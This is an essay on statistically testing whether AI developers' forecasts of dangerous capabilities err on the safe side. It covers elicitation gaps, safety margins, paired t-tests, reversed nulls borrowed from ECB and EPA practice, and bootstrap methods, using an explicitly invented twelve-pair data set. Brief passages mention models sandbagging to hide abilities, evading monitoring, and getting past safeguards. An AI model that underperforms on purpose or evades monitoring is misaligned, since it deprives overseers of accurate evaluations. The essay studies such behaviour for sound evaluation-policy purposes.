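Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, point out that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation methods is really a claim about a testing configuration. The same applies to forecasts. "The model will score 40%" is too vague to check unless the developer also says how testers will obtain the score. In a fair pair, the forecast and the result agree on five things:

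- **The model version.** In its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported success in 3 of 10 attempts. This looks like an elicitation gap, but McFadyen and colleagues attribute the success to a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the model.
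- **The suite.** McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each public benchmark, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones.
- **The scoring.** GPT-4 Turbo's 71% and 100% came from the same model and scaffold, but the higher figure allowed more than one attempt.
- **The tools.** A forecast that assumes a basic scaffold doesn't match a result from a specialized one.
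- **The computing budget.** AISI measures time horizons on cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but allows 100 million in its simulated networks.

When one of these differs, the analyst can sometimes adjust for it. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends comparing budgets by working out what a finished run would have scored if the testers had stopped it earlier. If a developer forecast 40% with 1 million tokens and the testers allowed 10 million, the testers might find from their logs that the score was 46% after the first million and 52% at the end. The forecasting error is then +6 points, and the larger budget accounts for another 6. This method needs only one run, though a model that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently. Analysts should choose the method of adjustment before they see the scores, and record the unadjusted result too.

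A forecast and a result can be misleading about safety even when their test conditions match. If the developer forecasts the score on a weak test and then runs the same test, d can be zero while g is 20 points. Matching the conditions shows whether the developer can predict test scores, but the comparison must also allow for g to show whether the developer would have been prepared for the capability.

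### Why forecasts need a margin

One way to allow for g is to require forecasts to exceed results by at least a margin m. The condition then changes from d ≤ 0 to d ≤ −m, and the usual statistical test needs only a small change. If m is at least as large as g, a forecast that meets the condition was also high enough to cover the capability the testers missed.

The most direct way to estimate m is to test some models again with much better elicitation and see how far their scores rise. The average rise is a poor choice of margin. If five re-tests find gaps of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 14 points, the average is 6, and a 6-point margin would have been too small twice. If the next gap is drawn independently from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 6 chance of being the largest of the six, and so of exceeding even a 14-point margin. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 re-tests, with the margin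 set at the largest gap found. The second round of elicitation won't find everything either, so the measured gaps are lower bounds on the true ones.

For computing time alone, testers can extrapolate a curve. If a model scores 50% with 1 million tokens, 56% with 10 million and 59% with 100 million, the second tenfold increase adds half as much as the first. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 3 points and the score levels off at 62%, so a developer that tests with 1 million tokens needs a margin of 12 points for computing time. The Decoder also reports a regular relationship between how long a task takes a human expert and how many tokens a model needs, which could help testers predict when a token budget will be too small for the longest tasks.

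Developers can use stress tests to estimate another part of the margin. If a developer trains a model that can score 60% on a test suite to hide that ability, and elicitation recovers only 54%, the missing 6 points are a reasonable starting allowance for sandbagging. This allowance covers only the kinds of sandbagging that the developer thought to imitate.

The margin should not be the same for every suite. The evidence suggests that it should be larger for hacking than for answering medical questions, and larger for new models than for the older ones the data came from. It should probably also depend on the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% is 29 points, or 1.2 in log-odds. The same rise in log-odds would take a model from 80% to 93%, which is only 13 points.

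A margin gives developers a reason to test well, because a company that can show its gaps are small can justify a smaller m. But it also brings back the problem of padding. If a regulator sets m at 30 points because of one famous case, most developers will have to prepare for capabilities their models don't have.

### Whether to forecast something easier

Since test scores depend so much on elicitation, developers might do better to forecast a measure that depends on it less. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. He also wanted them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must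 remain in control of the future*.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. This measure avoids several of the problems above, since testers can calculate it without a scaffold and refusals don't affect it. It also stays informative after models have solved every task in a benchmark, although progress will look slower as the loss approaches its unknown minimum. An analyst would have to subtract the result from the forecast to keep the sign of d consistent, because a loss below the forecast means the model did better than predicted.

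Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures:

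| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecast of 0.900 for o3's loss would have been almost exactly right, erring slightly on the safe side. But o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, which had nearly the same loss. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning step by step greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

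Kaplan worries about how companies would respond if limits were based on loss. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Companies also use different training data and test texts, so an outsider couldn't easily compare their loss figures.

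Pachocki's best argument is that new abilities have kept appearing as the loss fell, including some that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

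This is a serious weakness for judging whether forecasts err on the safe side. To choose a safeguard based on loss, a developer has to predict the loss and then predict which dangerous abilities come with it. The second prediction has proved difficult, and a record of accurate loss forecasts would test only the first. Kaplan suggests also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could forecast these too, but each would bring back the elicitation problems that loss avoids. It still seems better to forecast the dangerous ability itself, with a stated budget and a margin, and to use loss as an early warning that the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

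## One-sided paired tests and the burden of proof

The usual way to test whether forecasts are conservative on average is to take the difference d for every pair and check whether the mean is further below zero than chance would explain. The calculations here all use one invented data set, the twelve-pair example, in which a developer forecast the scores of four models on three evaluation suites and testers later measured them. The models appear in order of release, and the numbers are values of d in percentage points.

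| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Software | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | −7 | −8 | −8 |
| B | −6 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| C | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| D (newest) | +3 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too high. The three that were too low all concern model D.

### Why the test uses differences

Scores vary a lot with the difficulty of the suite. A model might score 80% on an easy suite and 20% on a hard one, and a competent forecaster will predict roughly those numbers. An unpaired test, which compares the average forecast with the average result as if they came from unrelated samples, counts that 60-point spread as noise. A paired test removes the spread by subtracting each forecast from the result on the same suite.

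To see why, let h be the score that a well-informed person would expect from this model on this suite. The result is r = h + e, where e is luck in the test. The forecast is f = h + c + u, where c is the forecaster's usual cushion and u is whatever else the forecaster got wrong. Then

d = r − f = −c + e − u

The suite's difficulty is part of h, so it cancels. If e and u average zero, the mean of d estimates −c, the quantity of interest.

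The gain in precision depends on the covariance, a measure of how closely forecasts and results rise and fall together:

Var(d) = Var(r) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(r, f)

Suppose the twelve forecasts and the twelve results each have a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of about 8.2 points for the difference between the averages. If the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.98, the paired standard error is about 1.2 points. An average difference of −4 points would then be about 3.5 standard errors from zero in the paired analysis, compared with about 0.5 in the unpaired one.

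AI researchers already recommend pairing when comparing two models on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance "free", since models tend to find the same questions hard, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice. Applying pairing to forecasts extends that work. The algebra is the same, but the correlation now comes from what the forecaster knew about the suites. If the forecasts were unrelated to difficulty, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance.

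Pairing also can't make up for a single unrepresentative set of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that pairing sharpens the comparison within one set of runs but doesn't show whether the methods would differ if someone repeated the whole exercise. If testers ran model A once, on a day when its tools kept failing, the three large negative differences would be precise but would reflect the tool failures.

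### Three tests of the same pairs

The *paired t-test* concerns the mean. The twelve differences add up to −48, so their mean is −4.0. Their standard deviation s comes from the squared distances to that mean, which add up to 170:

s = √(170 / 11) = 3.93

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean is s/√n = 3.93/√12 = 1.13. The test statistic t is the mean divided by its standard error:

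t = mean(d) / (s/√n) = −4.0 / 1.13 = −3.52

If the true mean were zero, t would follow Student's t-distribution with n − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution because s only estimates the true spread, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires t below −1.80 instead of −1.64. The p-value for t = −3.52 is about 0.002.

With a sample this small, the calculation is exact only if the differences follow a normal distribution. Like the other two tests in this section, it also assumes that the differences are independent. Model A's differences all lie between −9 and −7, which suggests that pairs from the same model are correlated, so the true p-values are probably larger than the calculated ones.

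The *sign test* counts the negative differences and ignores their sizes. Of the 4,096 possible patterns of signs, 299 have nine or more negatives. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, each pattern would be equally likely, so the p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and converting scores to log-odds doesn't affect it. But it discards so much information that the result here narrowly misses the 5% level.

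The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the order of the differences as well as their signs. The analyst ranks all twelve by absolute size, giving tied values their average rank, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. D's +1, +2 and +3 are the three smallest differences in absolute size, so their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6 out of a total of 78. Only 14 of the 4,096 possible patterns of signs give a sum of 6 or less, for a p-value of about 0.003. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their center. It tests that center, which equals the mean only if the symmetry holds.

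For safety, the choice among these tests matters most when one miss is very large. Suppose model D had beaten its cybersecurity forecast by 40 points instead of 3. The mean would be −0.9, s would rise to 13.3, and t would shrink to −0.24, with a p-value of 0.41. The Wilcoxon p-value would still be about 0.03, and the sign test's would stay at 0.073. Statisticians often prefer ranks because one extreme observation can't dominate them, but here that observation could come from the model that got past its safeguards. The t-test therefore seems the better main test here, with the sign test beside it as a check that doesn't depend on the scale. When the differences are far from normal, analysts can also get a p-value for the mean by *bootstrapping*, or drawing many new samples from the data.

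Whoever runs the test has to choose the method beforehand. The same twelve numbers give p-values of 0.002, 0.003 or 0.073 depending on the method, so a developer could report the first and a critic the last. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a rule against this for wastewater tests. EPA's *Module 6* (2024), a training course for regulators, tells them to name the statistical method in the discharger's permit.

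### Two opposite null hypotheses

So far the null hypothesis has been that the forecasts are not conservative, which the data had to refute. Euro area banking supervisors start from the opposite presumption.

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks the banks it supervises to check several of their risk estimates every year. One is *loss given default*, the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower stops paying. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) prescribe a one-sided paired t-test. For each loan whose recovery process ended during the year, the bank subtracts the estimated loss from the realized loss, so the sign convention matches that of d. The null hypothesis is that the estimate is greater than the true loss. The bank computes t as above and reports the probability of a value at least that high.

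Written in terms of d, the two null hypotheses are:

- The ECB's null: E[d] ≤ 0. The forecasts are presumed prudent, and only a large positive t counts against them.
- The reversed null: E[d] ≥ 0. The forecasts are presumed too low, and only a large negative t clears them.

For the twelve-pair example, the p-value is 0.998 under the ECB's null and 0.002 under the reversed one. The two always add up to 1 in a t-test, so one calculation gives both. The choice of null determines who benefits when the data are inconclusive. With twelve pairs and this much spread, a mean between −2.0 and +2.0 rejects neither null at the 5% level, so forecasts in that range are still presumed prudent under the ECB's rule but fail under the reversed one.

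Tasche objects to relying on the ECB's null alone. Failing to reject it amounts to an "acquittal" for lack of evidence, and Basel's demand for a margin of conservatism suggests that banks should show more than that. Tasche therefore tests both the ECB's null and its reverse. In one worked example, losses on 100 loans averaged 2.1 percentage points more than the bank had predicted. With equal weights, the p-value is 0.24 under the ECB's null and 0.76 under the reversed one. A supervisor using only the first test would find nothing wrong, even though the second does not show that the estimates were prudent.

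A developer can easily pass this test when the sample is small. Suppose it has just two pairs, and the models scored 10 and 20 points above their forecasts. The mean difference is +15 and the standard error is 5, so t is 3. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.10, so the test does not reject the presumption that the forecasts are prudent, even though both were serious underestimates. A developer that publishes few forecasts, or tests so erratically that s is large, is almost certain to pass.

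A non-significant result can mean little, as a survey of AI researchers shows. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) compares researchers' predictions about AI milestones, such as beating top players at poker, with what had happened by January 2022. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had collectively forecast that 3.92 milestones would be reached by then, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and two were. The difference is not statistically significant, but no count from one to seven would have been. For the 2019 survey, the interval ran from 0 to 4, so no shortfall could have been significant.

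The ECB does not treat its test as proof. In its instructions, it acknowledges that statistical tests have limits in small samples and states that the prescribed tools are not a minimum set of analyses for proving compliance. The instructions are not binding, but the ECB made the reporting mandatory through decisions addressed to each bank.

Tests of AI forecasts should not copy one detail of the ECB's procedure. Banks take the model in use at the end of the year, give it the information available before the default, and test what it would have estimated instead of the estimate they made at the time. This suits a supervisor who wants to know whether today's model is sound. It would also let an AI developer with a bad record show that its improved method would have done better. But someone who has seen the results can tune a method until it reproduces them. The test should therefore use the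 forecasts AI developers recorded, and recalculated ones can appear next to them as the developer's evidence of improvement.

### Which presumption suits AI

The main reason to presume that forecasts are too low is that wrongly passing a developer is more dangerous than wrongly failing one. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that in experiments measuring how far AI helps people do harm, missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, whereas behavioral science usually puts avoiding false alarms first. They also recommend that researchers who find no significant effect run an equivalence test, which can show that the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand, instead of reporting "no significant difference" as if it meant safety.

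The reversed null also gives developers a reason to collect good data. A larger s or a smaller n makes rejection less likely, which helps the developer under the ECB's null but hurts it under the reversed one. EPA introduced a reversed test for wastewater in 2010 partly for this reason. The older test's null was that the discharge was harmless, so a sloppy laboratory could help a polluter pass. The newer test's null is that the discharge is toxic, so a discharger with clean water gains from careful measurement. This incentive matters at least as much for AI, since the developer usually decides how many forecasts to record and how carefully to test.

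*Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in other dangerous industries with mature risk management, the burden of proof falls on the developer or manufacturer. *Declare and Justify* (2024) would apply this to the assumptions behind AI evaluations, including those that forecast what future models can do. It proposes that evaluation-based regulation should halt development if developers can't adequately justify those assumptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is milder and recommends ways to independently verify companies' safety claims. It cites the harm done when independent critics of the tobacco industry were kept from being heard.

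However, a developer with accurate forecasts will usually fail a test with a strict reversed null. If its forecasts are exactly right on average, E[d] is zero, and a test at the 5% level will clear it only 5% of the time. Even a developer whose forecasts are on average 1 point too high would pass only about one time in five with twelve independent pairs and the spread in the example. The easiest way to pass is to pad every forecast. Dischargers have a similar complaint about wastewater tests. The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity* argues that presuming every sample toxic until proven otherwise makes sewage plants more likely to fail when they have done nothing wrong.

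EPA controlled both kinds of error. It set the chance of failing clean water at 5% and let the chance of passing toxic water vary with the type of test, according to what laboratories can normally achieve. A regulator could do the same for AI by accepting a significance level of 10% or 20% in the first years, though this would lead to more undeserved passes.

Reversing the null may also set a burden of proof that some honest developers cannot meet. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that this was difficult to rule out with confidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such claims as one-sided tests in which the developer has to show that a model's success rate is below a set level. They found that several widely cited reports of missing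 capabilities rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. If a model fails every attempt at a task, it takes 59 independent failures to show at the 5% level that its success rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

A new developer has no record, so it would fail a test with the reversed null by default. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which discusses regulation generally and not forecasts, argues that missing evidence is a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence. On that reasoning, regulators could require developers to record forecasts now and apply the burden of proof later, once there is a record to test.

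The presumption doesn't have to be the same for every decision. Tasche uses the two nulls asymmetrically, with a stricter standard for declaring estimates prudent than for raising an alarm. Something similar would fit the EU's Code of Practice, which lets the accuracy of past assessments influence the width of a developer's safety margin. A developer that wants a narrower margin because of its good record should have to reject the reversed null, and a regulator that wants to impose a wider one because of a bad record should have to reject the ECB's null. If neither can, the existing margin stays. Whoever wants a change then bears the burden of proof, and a shortage of data doesn't count in either side's favor. This leaves open how wide the margin should be at the start, which is the decision that would matter for new developers.

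### Testing against a margin

Rejecting E[d] ≥ 0 shows only that the forecasts were too high by some amount, perhaps a tiny one. To test for the margin m that allows for weak elicitation, the analyst changes the null hypothesis to E[d] ≥ −m and adds m to the mean:

t = (mean(d) + m) / (s/√n)

With a margin of 1 point, the twelve-pair example gives t = −2.64 and a p-value of 0.011. At 2 points, t is −1.76 and the p-value is 0.053. At 3 points, the p-value is about 0.20. The largest margin the data can support at the 5% level is the distance from zero to the upper confidence bound on the mean:

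−4.0 + 1.80 × 1.13 = −1.96

An analyst can therefore report, with 95% confidence and assuming independence, that forecasts exceeded results by at least 1.96 points on average. This bound is more useful than a p-value because a reader can compare it with any estimate of the elicitation gap. If better tools would have raised the scores by 5 points, a lower bound of about 2 points is too small to show that the forecasts covered the gap, even though the p-value against zero was 0.002.

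Medical researchers developed the standard form of this test for *non-inferiority trials*, which compare a new drug with an established one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets the null hypothesis that the new drug is worse than the old one by M or more. Researchers fix M in advance and reject the null if the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is below M. This corresponds to a one-sided test at 2.5%, stricter than the 5% used here. At 2.5%, the largest margin that the twelve pairs support falls to 1.50 points.

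The margins work in opposite directions, though. In a drug trial, M is a tolerance, so a drug can pass while being slightly but definitely worse than the old one. EPA's tests for long-term effects also include a tolerance, since organisms in the diluted wastewater only have to do reliably better than 75% as well as those in clean water. For AI forecasts, m is an extra demand. A regulator worried about punishing accurate forecasters could use a tolerance instead and require only that forecasts be no more than 1 point too low on average. The null would then be E[d] ≥ +1, and the twelve-pair example would reject it easily, with t = −4.41. But a tolerance makes sense only if the measured scores are already close to the models' full ability.

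Drug trials also have a problem much like weak elicitation. If the established drug didn't work in a trial, perhaps because patients didn't take it, then showing that the new drug is nearly as good doesn't show that the new drug works. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real effect its *assay sensitivity*. A trial without a placebo group can't demonstrate this, so researchers have to rely on earlier studies. Similarly, we can't tell from the values of d whether the testers could have detected a dangerous ability, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as stress tests.

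### How many pairs a test needs

Power depends on the size of the true cushion, the spread of the differences and the number of pairs. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a normal approximation gives

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / δ)²

where δ is the true cushion that the analyst wants to detect. The two constants are the points that a standard normal variable falls below 95% and 80% of the time. With s = 3.93:

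| True cushion | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 11 |
| 2 points | 24 |
| 1 point | 96 |

Halving the cushion quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. The approximation slightly understates that number in small samples, and a t-test needs about 8 pairs to detect a 4-point cushion. Twelve pairs are enough to detect a cushion of about 3 points.

The same numbers apply to the ECB's null when forecasts are too low by δ. A regulator would need about 96 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of catching a developer whose forecasts are on average 1 point too low. A company that releases three models a year and tests each on three suites produces nine pairs a year, so collecting 96 would take more than a decade even if all nine were independent. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites an earlier power analysis that found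 the same problem in machine translation, where detecting small differences between systems would take an infeasible budget.

When the regulator requires a margin, δ is the part of the cushion beyond that margin. If forecasts are truly 4 points too high and the required margin is 3, δ is only 1 point and the test needs 96 pairs. A developer that wants to pass with few pairs therefore has to exceed the margin by a lot, which gives it another incentive to inflate its forecasts.

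Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for safety studies, which raises the requirement to 11 pairs for a 4-point cushion and 168 for a 1-point one. Reducing s is usually easier than waiting for more models. Testers can run each suite several times and average the scores, and developers can state exactly which tools and budget a forecast assumes. If these steps halved s, the number of pairs needed would fall by three-quarters. However, repeated runs only remove luck in the test and don't reduce variation in a forecaster's judgment from model to model.

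### What the average hides

The twelve-pair example passes the paired t-test comfortably even though its newest model beat every forecast, because the t-test ignores the order of the pairs. If model D had been the first release and model A the latest, t would still be −3.52, but the developer would appear to have learned to forecast cautiously. In the actual order, the mean difference rises from −8 to −5, stays at −5, and then reaches +2. A straight line through those four means rises by 3 points per model and would put the next model 3.5 points above its forecasts. Four means are weak evidence of a trend, but a possible trend matters because the developer has to prepare for the next model.

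*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns that, in comparisons between AI systems, one average can reflect small gains on most tasks or a few large reversals. The remedy is to look at the differences in groups, as the ECB does by having banks run its t-test on each loan grade as well as on the whole portfolio. The equivalent here is a separate test for each model. Model D's three differences have a mean of +2 and a standard error of 0.58, so t is 3.46 with two degrees of freedom. The p-value under the ECB's null is 0.037, so the test rejects the presumption of prudence for this model if its three pairs are independent.

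If all four sets of forecasts were exactly right on average, testing each model separately at the 5% level would give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which turns 0.037 into 0.15. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and advise reporting the raw and corrected values together. That seems right here, because a false alarm about model D would only lead the developer to do an extra check of its latest forecasts.

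Model D's results show how far a t-test can mislead someone who uses it to predict. The nine differences recorded before its release had a mean of −6.0 and a standard deviation of only 1.73, so t was −10.4 and the p-value was below 0.00001. If the next difference had come from the same distribution, it would have had a 95% chance of being below −2.6, but all three of model D's differences were positive.

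## Bootstrap tests and unequal weights

The t-test relies on a normal distribution, and the twelve differences don't look normal, because model D's three lie well above the other nine. The *bootstrap* uses resampling instead of the t-test's formula. It works as if the analyst wrote the twelve differences on slips of paper and put them in a hat. The analyst draws a slip, notes the number and puts the slip back, repeating this until there are twelve numbers. Some differences will appear two or three times, and on average about a third won't appear at all. The analyst takes the mean of this resample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the means estimates how much the average would vary by chance across new sets of twelve pairs from the same source.

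For the twelve pairs, the resample means have a standard deviation of 1.09 points, close to the standard error of 1.13 from the usual formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls bootstrapping unnecessary for the simple average of a large number of questions because the two methods agree in this way. There is more reason to try the bootstrap on a record of forecasts, which is much shorter than a benchmark and which an analyst may want to weight unequally. Like the t-test, this version of the bootstrap assumes that the pairs are independent. If pairs from the same model tend to be correlated, the analyst has to resample whole models.

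### From resamples to a p-value

The resamples come from the unadjusted data, so their means cluster around −4. But a p-value must be calculated under the null hypothesis that the true mean is zero or above.

*Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* (Hall and Wilson, 1991) shows why a bootstrap test should measure the resample means from the sample's own mean rather than from the hypothesized value. Its example tests whether 20 temperature readings with a mean of 454.6°C could come from a true mean of 440°C, a difference of 14.6 degrees. When the resample means were measured from 440, the 5% cutoff was 21.0 degrees, so the test did not reject 440. When they were measured from the sample mean, the cutoff was 7.4 degrees and the test rejected 440. The first method fails because the resample means center on the sample mean, so their distances from 440 already include the 14.6-degree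 difference, which raises the cutoff.

Tasche avoids this by shifting the cutoff. To test the null hypothesis that forecasts are not conservative, E[d] ≥ 0, the steps are:

1. Give each pair a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and compute the weighted mean difference Δ = Σwᵢdᵢ. For equal weights, each wᵢ is 1/n.
2. Draw n differences with replacement, choosing pair i with probability wᵢ each time, and take their plain mean.
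3. Repeat this R times. Tasche uses R = 999.
4. Count the resample means that are at or below 2Δ.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count)/(R + 1).

The cutoff is 2Δ because the resample means must center on zero under the null hypothesis. If Δ is −4, adding 4 to every resample mean achieves that. A shifted mean is at or below the observed −4 only if the unshifted mean was −8 or lower.

Adding 1 to the count treats the real data as one more resample, so the p-value can never be zero. With 999 resamples, the lowest possible value is 0.001. Tasche's printed formula runs the count from 1 to n, the number of pairs, but it should run to R, the number of resamples. With 100 pairs and 999 resamples, the largest p-value the printed formula could give is 0.101, yet Tasche reports values up to 1.

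Tasche also gives a normal approximation that needs no resampling:

z = √n × Δ / √(Σwᵢdᵢ² − Δ²)

In the twelve-pair example, the squared differences average 30.17. Subtracting 16 leaves 14.17, and its square root is 3.76. So z = 3.46 × (−4.0)/3.76 = −3.68, and the p-value is about 0.0001. The t-test gave 0.002 for the same data.

The approximation gives a smaller p-value for two reasons. It divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which moves the statistic from −3.52 to −3.68. It also uses the normal distribution, which treats the spread estimated from twelve pairs as exact. The second reason matters much more, since a value of −3.52 has a p-value of 0.0024 under the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom and 0.0002 under the normal.

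### Which bootstrap to trust

There are several ways to turn resamples into a test. The *percentile* bootstrap leaves the resample means where they are and asks what share are zero or higher. The *shifted* bootstrap is Tasche's version. The *studentized* bootstrap, which Hall and Wilson recommend, computes a t-statistic for each resample, using the resample's own standard error:

t* = (resample mean − observed mean) / (standard error of the resample)

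The p-value is the share of t* values at or below the observed t.

Twelve pairs have 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, possible ordered resamples. That is too many to draw, but algebra can count the ones that matter, so the p-values for the percentile and shifted versions below are exact:

| Method | p-value for the twelve pairs |
|---|---|
| Shifted bootstrap | 0.0000008 |
| Normal approximation | 0.0001 |
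| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0003 |
| t-test | 0.002 |
| t-test corrected for skewness | 0.011 |

These methods disagree by a factor of more than 10,000, mostly because the data are skewed. Model D's results lie 5 to 7 points above the mean, while no result lies more than 5 points below it. The shifted bootstrap centers the differences on zero, so the lowest value it can draw is −5. A mean of −4 is then almost impossible, because nearly every draw would have to come from model A. Model D's underestimates therefore make the evidence for caution look stronger under the shifted bootstrap.

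The last row uses a correction that Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives for skewed data:

t₁ = t + κ(2t² + 1), where κ = skewness/(6√n)

The twelve differences have a skewness of 0.70, so κ is 0.034 and t₁ is −2.65. In one of Hesterberg's examples, an interval with this kind of skewness correction almost matches the studentized bootstrap interval. If a developer's forecasts are usually a little too high and occasionally far too low, d has a long upper tail, and tests that don't correct for the skew will too often lead us to conclude that the forecasts are conservative.

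Hesterberg calls the shifted version, in its form as a confidence interval, "almost the worst of everything". The percentile interval is too narrow in small samples, even for normal data, because it amounts to using the normal distribution instead of the t distribution and dividing by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance. A one-sided error rate that should be 2.5% is about 4.8% with 10 observations and 7.7% with 5. For strongly skewed data, the studentized bootstrap needs about 100 observations to bring its one-sided error rates within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The t-test needs nearly 5,000 and the shifted bootstrap more than 8,000.

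No version is best for every kind of data. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, drew samples of ten from a skewed distribution and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true mean. The studentized bootstrap's intervals did so 94% of the time and the t-test's 90%, though the bootstrap's were 40% longer on average. But Owen also describes a study of 2,400 numerical integration problems with nearly symmetrical but heavy-tailed estimates. There the percentile bootstrap's coverage was too low on 1,698 problems, the studentized bootstrap's on 81 and the t-test's on 3.

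The studentized bootstrap fails with very few pairs. If the analyst resamples model D's three differences, one resample in nine contains the same difference three times. The standard error of such a resample is zero, so t* is usually infinite, and the 95% confidence interval covers every number. Repeated values cause the same problem in larger samples. Owen found infinite intervals with as many as 19 observations when the data were small counts.

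Some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable. Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no useful confidence interval for a mean is exact for every distribution. The theorem does not apply when the data have known limits, as test scores do. Once the forecast is fixed, d can vary only within a range 100 points wide. But with twelve independent differences, a standard bound based on those limits (Hoeffding's inequality) would reject the null hypothesis at 5% only if the differences averaged about −35 points or lower. In *On Bootstrap Tests of Hypotheses*, Loh and Zheng (2009) found that in simple problems with normal and exponential data, bootstrap tests usually reject true null hypotheses more often than they should, sometimes even in very large samples.

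A t-test with the correction for skewness, or a studentized bootstrap, is probably the most sensible choice for a dozen pairs. The shifted bootstrap is easier to justify when there are a hundred pairs and little skew.

### When the weights change the answer

In Tasche's example of 100 loans, the equally weighted test gave no evidence of prudence, with losses 2.1 points higher than predicted and a p-value of 0.76. When Tasche weighted each loan by its exposure, the amount the bank expected to be owed at default, losses were 9.8 points lower than predicted and the p-value was 0.001. The bank had overestimated its losses on large loans and underestimated them on many small ones.

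Under Tasche's rule, both tests must pass to establish prudence, but either one can raise an alarm. The result for the 100 loans is inconclusive because the equally weighted test fails to establish prudence and neither test comes close to raising an alarm.

Requiring forecasts to pass both tests limits wrongful clearance. If the forecasts are too low on either average, the test of that average will wrongly clear them at most 5% of the time, provided it works as intended, and adding a second test can only lower that rate. The second test also increases false alarms. When forecasts are exactly right on both averages, each test can raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one can be as high as 10%. That is acceptable as long as an alarm leads to a closer look and not straight to a penalty.

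However, the weighted p-value of 0.001 deserves less trust than it seems to. Tasche's procedure makes 100 draws however unequal the weights are, and a few large loans carry much of the weight. Owen gives the standard formula for the effective sample size of weighted data:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The two largest loans each have 8% of the weight, and the third largest has 4%. Even if the other 97 shared the rest equally, the effective sample size would be only 47, and using 47 instead of 100 in the normal approximation raises the p-value to 0.017. Tasche also tries multiplying each difference by its weight and treating the products as an ordinary sample. This gives p-values of 0.066 with the t-test and 0.070 with the bootstrap, so the weighted evidence for prudence is no longer significant at the 5% level. Whoever sets the weights therefore also has to specify how the test will use them.

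### Weighting by severity of harm

For AI, the equivalent of a loan's exposure is how much harm could follow if a model is more capable than forecast. The amount depends on what the test covers and arguably on the model, since dangerous abilities are most likely to lack safeguards when the most capable model is underestimated.

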